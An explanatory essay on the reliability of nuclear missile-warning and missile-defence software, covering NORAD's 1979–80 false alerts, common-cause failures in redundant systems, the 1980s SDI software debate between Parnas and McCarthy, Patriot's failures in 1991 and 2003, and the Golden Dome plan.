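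Officers recognised the error because some sensors also sent their data directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, they confirmed the error in less than six minutes. A short Air Force chronology, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

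Brown told President Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was treated as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980 the computer at a new radar site identified a simulated missile as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted in either case. Before the second test, NORAD had given all users 72 hours' notice and opened a telephone line between them, so they recognised the mistake at once.

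A more lasting repair was to physically separate testing from live operations. The Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain with its own copy of the system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NORAD also set up a unit to keep test data out of live systems. Dave Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the unit oversees about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and has had no such incident since 1980. This is a good record, but by the rule of 3/n, even 35 years without an incident would only support an upper limit of one every 12 years.

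### The failed chip of June 1980

The next false alerts began with a 46-cent chip. The fault reached the bomber crews in five steps:

1. The chip failed intermittently in a NORAD minicomputer that put the results of warning analysis into messages for other command posts.
2. To check that the lines were working, the minicomputer sent messages continuously. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip changed some of the zeros to 2s.
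3. The messages carried none of the standard error checks, so the receiving computers displayed the altered numbers.
4. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route. The staff in Colorado saw nothing wrong, and they had no display of what they were sending out.
5. At Strategic Air Command, the duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack.

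Borning wrote that the chip filled the "missiles detected" field with random digits. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported more specifically, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that the wrong digit was always a 2 and that only its position and destination were random. In the usual binary codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one faulty memory cell could explain this pattern.

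A simple check detects errors of this kind. The sender adds one bit to each character so that the number of 1s is always even. If a fault changes one bit, the number becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message. A stronger version, the cyclic redundancy check, treats the whole message as one number, divides it by an agreed number using a special arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. Either check works only if the sender calculates it before the message reaches the faulty part.

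The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the events of 3 June. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Six minutes after the first false display, it showed 2,020 missiles apparently reported by the northern radars. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed. The crews of about 100 B-52s started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. According to Brown's memo, the emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, whereas Borning says the alert ended after just over three minutes.

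The officers had three reasons for doubt: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason came from the system's design, but the other two depended on how the chip happened to fail. A fault that sent the same believable number to every command post would have removed both.

NORAD's engineers tried to find the cause on the live system. They installed a program to catch the error if it recurred and kept the computers in the same arrangement to try to reproduce it. On 6 June the error came back, the new program failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

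The later changes addressed each step except the failure of the chip itself:

| What let the error spread | What NORAD or Strategic Air Command changed |
|---|---|
| Line checks looked like attack warnings | Line checks now used a different format |
| Messages had no error check | Engineers added parity and cyclic redundancy checks |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A new display showed them, and an alarm sounded when one reported an attack |
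| Any indication sent crews to their aircraft | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors |

The diagnosis of a faulty chip was never certain. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Hart and Goldwater list several laboratories that examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as a cause. Fortunately, an error check catches an altered message whatever altered it. GAO accordingly attributed the June alerts to insufficient checks on outgoing messages.

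### What a second channel adds

NORAD's computer system had two channels, each with its own minicomputer, so a spare was available when the chip failed. But operators switch to a standby when the main machine stops, and the machine with the bad chip kept running. To catch wrong answers, a designer has to run both channels at once and compare their outputs. Comparing two channels shows when they disagree but not which one is right, so designers often use three and accept the majority result.

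The benefit depends on whether the channels fail independently. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, or p = 0.001. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability p², or once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5 per cent, the first term is 1 in 20,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Shared causes account for only a twentieth of each channel's failures, but for almost all the cases in which both channels fail together.

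| Arrangement | Probability that all channels fail |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 |

A third channel is almost worthless here, because a shared cause disables it too. Separating the first two channels better is worth much more.

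A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama showed how a shared cause of failure can escape notice. On 22 March 1975 a worker used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the foam around the cables caught fire. The station had several emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other jobs. A diagram of the cooling systems would have shown them as separate because it would have left out the cable routes.

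NORAD had a similar weakness in its electricity supply. Two computers that share a power supply can both stop when it fails. In 1981 GAO found an urgent need for a supply that would keep the computers in Cheyenne Mountain running through an interruption. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony, the new supply would not be ready until November 1985.

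### Separately written programs

Spare hardware with its own cabinet and power supply can fail almost independently of the original, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In the late 1970s researchers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system accepts the answer that the majority of the programs give.

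*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates what this would achieve if the programs failed independently. Suppose each of three programs fails once in a million runs. Two of them then fail together about three times in a trillion runs, so at one run a second the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could lie anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100. Testing cannot easily settle the figure, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as many tests as showing directly that the whole system is reliable.

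Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program separately from a shared specification. The program, part of a simplified missile defence system, had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

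The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 125. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programs that failed together contained different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs, such as radar points that lay almost in a straight line.

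Voting among three programs would still have helped. The average program failed on roughly 690 of the million inputs. Based on the counts of joint failures, three programs chosen at random would have lost their correct majority on about 37, or about a nineteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

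Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the method strictly enough. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a strict version, with rules that isolate the teams, controlled communication with the people who wrote the specification, and deliberate differences in how each team works. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) answered that some critics had misdescribed the experiment and its conclusions. Knight and Leveson had tested whether failures were independent, and had advised care in using the method without calling it useless. Stricter rules may well reduce shared failures, but supporters would still have to measure the reduction, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that measurement too.

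For years the main obstacle to N-version programming was the cost of paying several teams to write the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. If the same model writes every version, its habits are a likely cause of shared faults. Any omission in the specification also affects every version. If the specification for the Thule radar left out the moon, a hundred programs written from it could all have reported the moon as an attack.

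### The delay to the first space shuttle

A backup also needs connections to the system it protects, and these can cause new faults. Four of the space shuttle's computers ran identical software, so one programming mistake could have disabled them all. NASA therefore added a fifth computer running software written by a different company. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled first launch, the fifth computer failed to synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight for two days.

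John Garman, a NASA software manager, later explained the cause. When the first computer started up, there was about a 1 in 67 chance that it would set part of its schedule one cycle early. The other three main computers matched it, so the four agreed. The backup, a fifth computer, checked for their data at fixed times and ignored some of it because it arrived at the wrong time. The mistake was in the main software, but it stopped the launch only because the backup had to synchronize with the main computers.

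Engineers who started the computers 50 times in tests would have had a 47 per cent chance of never seeing the problem. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and no crew ever had to hand control to the backup. The backup could still have been worthwhile, because it was meant to protect against a rare disaster, but it also added a way for the system to fail.

### Safety devices in warheads

Designers of nuclear warheads face an easier problem and have solved it with simpler means. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits their success to three principles, which modern American warheads apply roughly as follows:

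- **Isolation:** A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the warhead, so that electricity from lightning or damaged wiring cannot reach them. The only ways through are switches called strong links, which stay open until they receive the right signal.
- **Incompatibility:** The signal is a pattern of 24 pulses of two types, chosen so that no accident is likely to imitate it. There are about 16.8 million possible patterns.
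- **Inoperability:** A part that the warhead needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails in a fire before the barrier and the strong links do.

Designers put weak links close to strong links so that the same fire reaches both. This shared exposure makes the warhead safer because the heat disables the weapon through the weak links before it threatens the strong-link switches. The devices are mostly mechanical and contain no software, so engineers can burn them, crush them and inspect every part.

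An earlier accident shows why several safety devices may not be enough. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up operated some of the safety devices on one bomb just as a deliberate release would have. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

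Leveson also points to the bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in 1968, neither of which caused a nuclear explosion. These crashes are weaker evidence for the three principles, because the first warheads that combined all three entered service only in the late 1970s.

### Leveson's case for simplicity

Nancy Leveson, by then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted nuclear command and control to follow the same approach. She argued that cautious engineering was the main reason false alerts had never led to a loss, and that designers should minimize software, use simpler hardware where they could verify it better, and disconnect critical systems from outside networks. She would have excluded AI because nobody could give enough assurance that it would behave correctly.

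She argues that traditional safety analysis looks for failures, so it may miss accidents like the one at Warsaw, in which the software met its requirements. In 1999, the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during descent and produced a brief, expected signal. As instructed, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. In another case, a navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead, as the test plan required. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so software designed to choose the best-placed missile fired a live one instead.

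A backup copy of the lander's software would also have shut down the engines. Backups protect against parts that break, but the accidents Leveson describes came from interactions between parts that were working correctly. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. The 84 computers in NORAD's 427M system could form 3,486 pairs, and a network of 200 systems could form 19,900. Most pairs never exchange data directly, but someone has to establish which ones do.

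Leveson accepted that a system simple enough to remove the problem might be unable to do its job. She preferred to remove unnecessary complexity and develop better methods for analysing the rest. These methods treat safety as a matter of control. Engineers identify what must never happen, such as an accidental launch, and check that some person or machine can prevent it and receives the information needed to do so. This check would have exposed the missing display at NORAD in 1980, because the staff were responsible for messages they could not see.

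Her account of the past is less convincing. By 1981 the 427M system had more than 10 million software instructions, so simplicity cannot explain why its false alerts did no harm. A better explanation is that officers had direct data from the sensors and time to compare it. The warhead is also an imperfect model for a warning system, because a warhead can stay safe for decades by doing nothing and a warning system cannot.

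### How independent the two sensors are

Two-sensor confirmation is the most important backup in missile warning. Borning judged that satellites and radars were very unlikely to raise a false alert together under normal circumstances. But even small departures from independence make joint false alerts much more frequent. Suppose again that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report on any night. If the errors are independent, both sensors give false reports on the same night about once in 2,700 years, but if 5 per cent of the errors share a cause, this happens about once in 54 years.

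The most obvious shared causes of error arise after the data leaves the sensors. In 1980 most of the radars sent their data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. According to Smith's article on the test unit, the 1979 simulation contained messages from both satellites and radars. The article is wrong on some points (the declassified memos contradict its claim that officers notified the president), but its account of the simulation fits Brown's description of the display. False data in the central computers could therefore imitate two independent sensors. The officers avoided being misled because they checked the original sensor data instead of relying on NORAD's display.

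Two sensors also give no protection when the rocket is real, because both correctly detect the launch but officers can misjudge where the rocket is going or why someone fired it. Such misjudgments caused the alerts of March 1980, over a Soviet submarine exercise, and of 1995, over a Norwegian research rocket. Confirmation by a second sensor might even make officers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

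Enemy interference with the network would be another shared cause of errors, which the usual calculation leaves out because it assumes that errors happen by chance.

### Modernising the system

NORAD's earlier attempts at modernisation often added complexity. GAO found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to respond to events as they happened. Programmers had to compensate with more complicated software, which cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of the software budget. Eight contractors and four contract offices shared the work, which ran five years late. In 1985 GAO reported that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that false reports continued. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work on five replacement programmes, no phase of any of them was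 in operation.

Current plans put many more parts in orbit. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a network of at least 300 satellites in low orbits, some to detect and track missiles and others to relay data, with lasers linking them. In *Laser Communications* (2025), GAO reported that by December 2024 two of the four contractors for the first group of satellites had not demonstrated any of the eight planned abilities of these links. GAO objected that the agency was buying later groups before showing that the technology worked.

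A large network of infrared satellites is a useful backup because an enemy would have to destroy many of them to blind it, and two satellites that view the same place from different angles are unlikely to detect the same glare from the sun. But more infrared satellites do not provide a second kind of sensor, and satellites that share software or ground stations can fail together. The network must also work with older radars and command posts during the transition, which creates more connections for engineers to analyse.

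Modernisation could also remove a safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, which was checking warnings against the individual sensors. Borning warned that programs that merge data from many sensors into a single picture leave people less time to check the result. Merging can filter out errors that affect one sensor, but officers who see only the merged picture cannot tell whether a false attack came from the sensors or from the program. A direct feed from each sensor to each command post would preserve that check, and could be much simpler than the system it checks.

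## Judging a system that cannot be tried in real use

NORAD discovered the faults of 1979 and 1980 because its warning system ran every day. A defense against nuclear missiles could not be tested through daily use, since its first full trial would be a nuclear war. In the 1980s Americans argued over whether anyone could reasonably trust the software for such a defense.

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. Its planners wanted to track and attack Soviet missiles in every phase of flight, using sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by a panel advising the programme, describes these phases. A missile's engines burn for several minutes, during which it is hot, fragile and easy to find. It then releases about ten warheads,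 perhaps with many decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Their final descent through the atmosphere may last only 40 seconds.

Software would have to detect missile launches, predict their targets, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons, aim them and judge whether each shot had hit. Assigning weapons well would matter because most of those in orbit would be out of range. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so only about 2.5 per cent of an evenly spread fleet could reach missiles rising from a single site.

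### Parnas's argument

David Parnas resigned from the Eastport panel in June 1985 for technical reasons and sent eight short essays with his letter. He had worked on software for military aircraft and told the New York Times that he had no general objection to weapons development (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts by contrasting software with other engineering products. Most traditional products behave continuously, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the result. If a bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, engineers can trust it at 15. Other devices have so few states that engineers can test every one. Computer chips have many more states, but they consist of repeated copies of small circuits that manufacturers can test completely.

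Software has a huge number of states and little repetition. A program that stores only 300 independent yes-or-no values has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Neighbouring states need not behave alike, so a counter can work at 65,535 and fail at 65,536. Dividing a program into small modules helps, but Parnas thought people could not follow all the ways the modules might interact.

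Useful software exists anyway because programmers work by trial and error. Companies release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers accept, and users find many of the rest. Military programmers did the same in the field. Parnas recalled helicopters carrying them to ships, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. He gave six reasons why this process could not work for SDI:

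1. **Unknown targets.** Programmers have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle.
2. **Unknown equipment.** Nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive an attack. Parnas had seen software cope with lost parts only where designers could predict the failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.
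3. **No realistic test.** Even small changes to aircraft software required flight tests, and errors still appeared in combat.
4. **No repairs.** The war would last about an hour, too short a time to find and correct a mistake.
5. **Strict deadlines.** The amount of computing would depend on the attack, so programmers could not work out the worst case in advance.
6. **Size and change.** The shield would combine many large programs, and their owners would keep changing them separately.

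Better methods would not remove these difficulties. In 1977 Parnas began rebuilding a navy program using the best academic techniques. He expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors, but applying them well depended on experience with similar systems, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Proving a program correct required a trustworthy specification, and nobody could write one for SDI. Expert systems could not help either, because no human was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

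Parnas argued of the SDI software that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He did not try to prove that it would fail. Parnas (1986) concluded in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a government that did not trust its missile defense could not give up deterrence, so the fear of nuclear weapons would remain.

### McCarthy's reply and the telephone network

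John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, drafted a reply that summer, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He argued that no law of computer science prevented programmers from making a very large program reliable without wartime tests. The usual estimate of ten million instructions was only a guess, he argued, because nobody had chosen the sensors or weapons yet. He noted that programmers already wrote code for emergencies too dangerous to create on purpose. In his view, they could test SDI in simulations harsher than a real war and prove parts of the program correct. They would have years to improve both methods while others built the weapons. McCarthy added that the enemy's decoys and jammers would also depend on programs that were hard to debug.

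In December McCarthy drafted a second argument, *Statement on SDI* (1985). He argued that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, and that software was a small part of most military budgets, so planners could spend much more on SDI's software if it proved unusually difficult. He admitted that he was relying on impressions from newspapers and proposed a proper survey. Even a survey would not remove another weakness in his comparison, which is that space engineers could correct their software between flights, while SDI's programmers would have no chance to correct theirs after its only battle.

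McCarthy's best example was the American telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as SDI's and more complex, and that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, told the Senate that comparable systems on the ground had already demonstrated most of what SDI would need.

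Some of the people who designed and maintained those telephone switches disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, quotes a letter in which they wrote that new equipment rarely worked reliably when the company first connected it to the network, despite rigorous tests. They also wrote that new software contained about one error per thousand lines, and that further testing and simulation could not find every error. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would enter service with about 10,000 errors. Most might do little harm, but nobody would know which ones were serious.

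The Office of Technology Assessment also compared the telephone network and SDI with Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s that never saw combat:

| Reason to trust the software | Telephones | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Low cost of a failure | Yes | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
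| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

AT&T's telephone network shows that people can make very large programs dependable. It also supports Parnas's account of how they do it, because AT&T's engineers could route calls around a broken switch and repair it. Most of the people who attacked the network wanted free calls, so they needed it to keep working.

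### A loosely linked shield

The remaining members of the Eastport panel accepted more of Parnas's case than McCarthy did. They expected the software to contain errors and thought that no single programming technique would solve the problem. They also criticised the contractors, who had designed the weapons first and treated the software that controlled them as an accessory costing less than 5 per cent of the total. The panel warned that excessively complex software "can not be produced at any cost".

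The panel proposed changing the shield so that it needed simpler software. Earlier designs had tended to use one shared file that tracked every object in space. The panel instead proposed small battle groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own, sending summaries upwards and receiving general orders. If each platform chose its own targets while the missiles were rising, some would waste shots on the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, this meant firing about 20 percent more shots.

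In return, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole shield would perform. The panel compared this with how planners judge nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 per cent of the force to do so, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's.

As with backup channels, the inference holds only if the groups fail independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack will expose a flaw they all share, the chance of complete failure is at least 5 per cent, however many there are. The panel suggested buying hardware and software from different suppliers, which should help, though Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. All the groups would also rely on the same assumptions about Soviet decoys.

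The panel still wanted some coordination. Neighbouring satellites would combine their views of a missile to locate it accurately, and the shield would divide targets among its weapons as the warheads coasted through space. The panel acknowledged that engineers could not easily test this division of targets directly and would have to rely on simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment added that reliable procedures for exchanging a little data are nearly as hard to design as those for exchanging a lot, and that isolated groups need more complex software to make up for the information they lack. It also noted that the analysis behind the 20 per cent figure was not available.

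Borning doubted the existing command systems because nobody had tried them in a realistic crisis. His objection applied more strongly to SDI, which lacked even the warning system's record of routine operation.

### Whether an imperfect shield would be useful

McCarthy and the Eastport panel both argued that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect. The programme's first stage was meant to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the programme's managers had never aimed to stop every warhead in an unlimited attack.

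A tactic called adaptive preferential defence shows how much a limited shield might achieve. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, 2,000 warheads are approaching 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and half face three. The defenders have 1,000 interceptors that never miss:

- If they choose warheads at random, each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of getting through. About 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive, and about 62 of the others, because all three warheads must be stopped. The total is about 312.
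- If they first protect the targets that face one warhead, they save all 500 and have 500 interceptors left. At three per target, these save another 166. The total is 666.

The tactic more than doubles the number of surviving targets with the same interceptors. But the software must predict where each warhead will land and avoid wasting interceptors on decoys. An imperfect shield would therefore gain most from coordination that engineers could test only by simulation.

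Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who thought that existing methods could produce the software, asked how good the system had to be. According to Adams in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Parnas answered that the owners must know, with high confidence, how good the system is and that it will not fail catastrophically. A shield that was certain to stop 60 per cent of warheads could be useful, but one that might stop either 90 per cent or none would be much harder to plan around, even if its average performance were the same.

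Supporters sometimes estimated the share of warheads that would get through the shield by multiplying the failure rates of its layers. Three layers that each stopped 90 per cent of the warheads would let through only 1 in 1,000, or ten out of 10,000. In a later essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Parnas objected that nobody had evidence for the 90 per cent figure and that the layers would not be independent. If there were a 1 in 20 chance that a shared mistake would disable all three, the average number getting through would rise from ten to about 500.

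Parnas's argument is strongest against Reagan's original goal, because a country that gives up its nuclear missiles needs to know that its shield works. It is weaker against the goal of deterrence, because Soviet planners could not have tested the American shield either and might have hesitated to attack even if it was useless. Parnas and the Eastport panel were partly answering different questions. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz replied to Parnas and another critic that the panel had dealt with technical and management matters and had not been asked to propose national policy.

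### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisers included Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel, concluded that there was a significant probability that the shield would "suffer a catastrophic failure" when first used in a real war. It defined such a failure as performing at 10 per cent or less of the expected level, so a shield designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop no more than 1,000. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously. It gave no figure because it thought any estimate of the software's dependability would be subjective.

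It also doubted that the shield could pass realistic tests in peacetime. In complex programs, changes eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them, so repairs made after one test might cause a failure in the next. American programmers would also have to respond to each new Soviet decoy or tactic, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software changed.

The managers of SDI replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate tests would be possible. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. That precedent is fair but limited, because a government can accept untested systems more easily when it has other forces to fall back on. The programme's spending also suggested that its managers relied heavily on simulation, which received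 about 28 per cent of the $276 million for battle management. About 1 per cent went on making hardware and software tolerate faults.

A government could still decide to trust a missile defense that had passed every available test. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that if the defense then deterred an attack, nobody would ever learn whether it would have worked.

### Missing an attack and firing by mistake

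A missile defense system can fail by letting warheads through or by firing when nobody has attacked. Peacetime operation provides much better evidence about mistaken firing than about missed warheads. Thousands of harmless launches a year would show whether the software misidentified ordinary rockets as an attack, but they would not show whether it could stop a massed attack or how it would behave in a crisis, with forces moving and sensors jammed.

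The Eastport panel noted that none of the proposed orbiting weapons could cause damage on the ground, so firing them by mistake would be far less dangerous than launching nuclear missiles by mistake. But weapons that can hit missiles can usually hit satellites too. If a missile shield destroyed a harmless rocket or a Soviet warning satellite during a crisis, Soviet leaders might take it for the start of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if both countries had such shields, each would have a strong reason to attack the other's shield first.

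The panel's safeguard was to keep the release of weapons under human control. Commanders could make permission as hard to obtain for one battle group as for the whole shield, or arm only some of the groups. But the time leaders spend deciding reduces how far an interceptor can travel. If it has 150 seconds to reach a rising missile and leaders use 30 of them, its reach falls by about a fifth. The area it covers depends on the square of its reach, so the fleet would need nearly 1.6 times as many satellites. Designers can avoid the cost of the extra satellites by letting the computer fire sooner, but this makes a mistaken activation more likely.

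### Patriot at Dhahran

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles, has made both kinds of error in war. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the area but did not fire. GAO traced the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992):

1. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on.
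2. To convert the count into seconds, it multiplied by one tenth. In binary, one tenth never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so its value was too small by about 0.000000095.
3. The battery had been running for about 100 hours. By then the count had reached 3.6 million, and the calculated time was wrong by 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.
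4. A Scud travels about 1,700 metres a second, so in 0.34 seconds it covers more than half a kilometre. After first detecting the missile, the radar looked for it in the wrong place, found nothing and dropped it.

Patriot was meant to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move often, so its designers did not expect it to run for days. GAO calculated that after about 20 hours the error was large enough for the system to lose track of a Scud. Israeli crews had noticed the error and reported it two weeks before the attack. Restarting the computer would have cleared it, but the US Army warned its crews against "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Programmers finished a correction on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

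This fault shows how an assumption about normal use can fail in war. It does not show that missile-defence software is untestable, because a routine test lasting 100 hours could have exposed the fault. Programmers had weeks to repair Patriot and the repair still arrived too late, while a nuclear war lasting an hour would have left them no time to attempt one.

Patriot's performance remained in dispute even after combat. The army claimed that the system had stopped most of the Scuds it engaged, but GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements.

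### Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

The British inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its rules for recognising such missiles were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, including some that Iraq was unlikely to use. The aircraft's identification signal had probably also failed, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The designers had faced the problem Parnas described, because they didn't know what the enemy would fire. Stricter rules would have protected the Tornado but might have missed a real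 missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had destroyed at least eight. It had also shot down two coalition aircraft, or about 1 for every 20,000 of the roughly 41,000 missions that coalition aircraft flew. Because there were so few enemy missiles, roughly one in every five objects that Patriot destroyed was friendly.

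### Tests of the present American shield

The United States keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small number of long-range missiles, mainly from North Korea. The interceptors have hit their targets in about 12 of some 20 intercept tests since 1999, or roughly 60 per cent. With so few tests, the true success rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent.

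Commanders can fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 60 per cent chance of success and their failures are independent, four will stop the warhead about 97 per cent of the time. If a quarter of each interceptor's failures come from a cause that makes all four fail, the figure falls to about 89 per cent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others, so shared failures are likely.

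Most of the test failures came from hardware, as McCarthy would have expected. Software caused at least one, in December 2004, when an automatic check stopped an interceptor from leaving its silo because programmers had set one of the check's limits too strictly. The check would have prevented the launch of a faulty rocket, but in a war it would also have kept a usable one on the ground.

The tests are also easier than a war would be. The crews know roughly when to expect the target, and the Pentagon's testing office has credited the system only with the ability to stop a small number of missiles with simple decoys. The test results don't apply to a large attack by Russia, which could send many more warheads, use better decoys and destroy the radars first.

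These partial successes rebut the broadest version of Parnas's argument. Computers can find a warhead, track it and guide another object into it, and large defensive programs can be useful despite their errors. Shorter-range defences have done still better in combat. Israel said that it and its allies stopped nearly all of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran fired in April 2024. But these systems improved as Parnas described, through use, failure and repair. Patriot's record against missiles in 2003, for example, followed 12 years of changes prompted by the Gulf War. The designers of a shield against a massed nuclear attack would have no earlier battle to learn from.

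### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national shield, later named Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country, including Russia and China. Like SDI, it is meant to include orbiting interceptors that attack missiles as they rise. In May he put the cost at $175 billion, promised a working system within about three years and predicted a success rate close to 100 per cent.

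Independent estimates of the shield's cost vary with what it must stop. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. That September, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that the whole shield could cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on the version. The cost is high mainly because most satellites are in the wrong place at any moment. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles fired together would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

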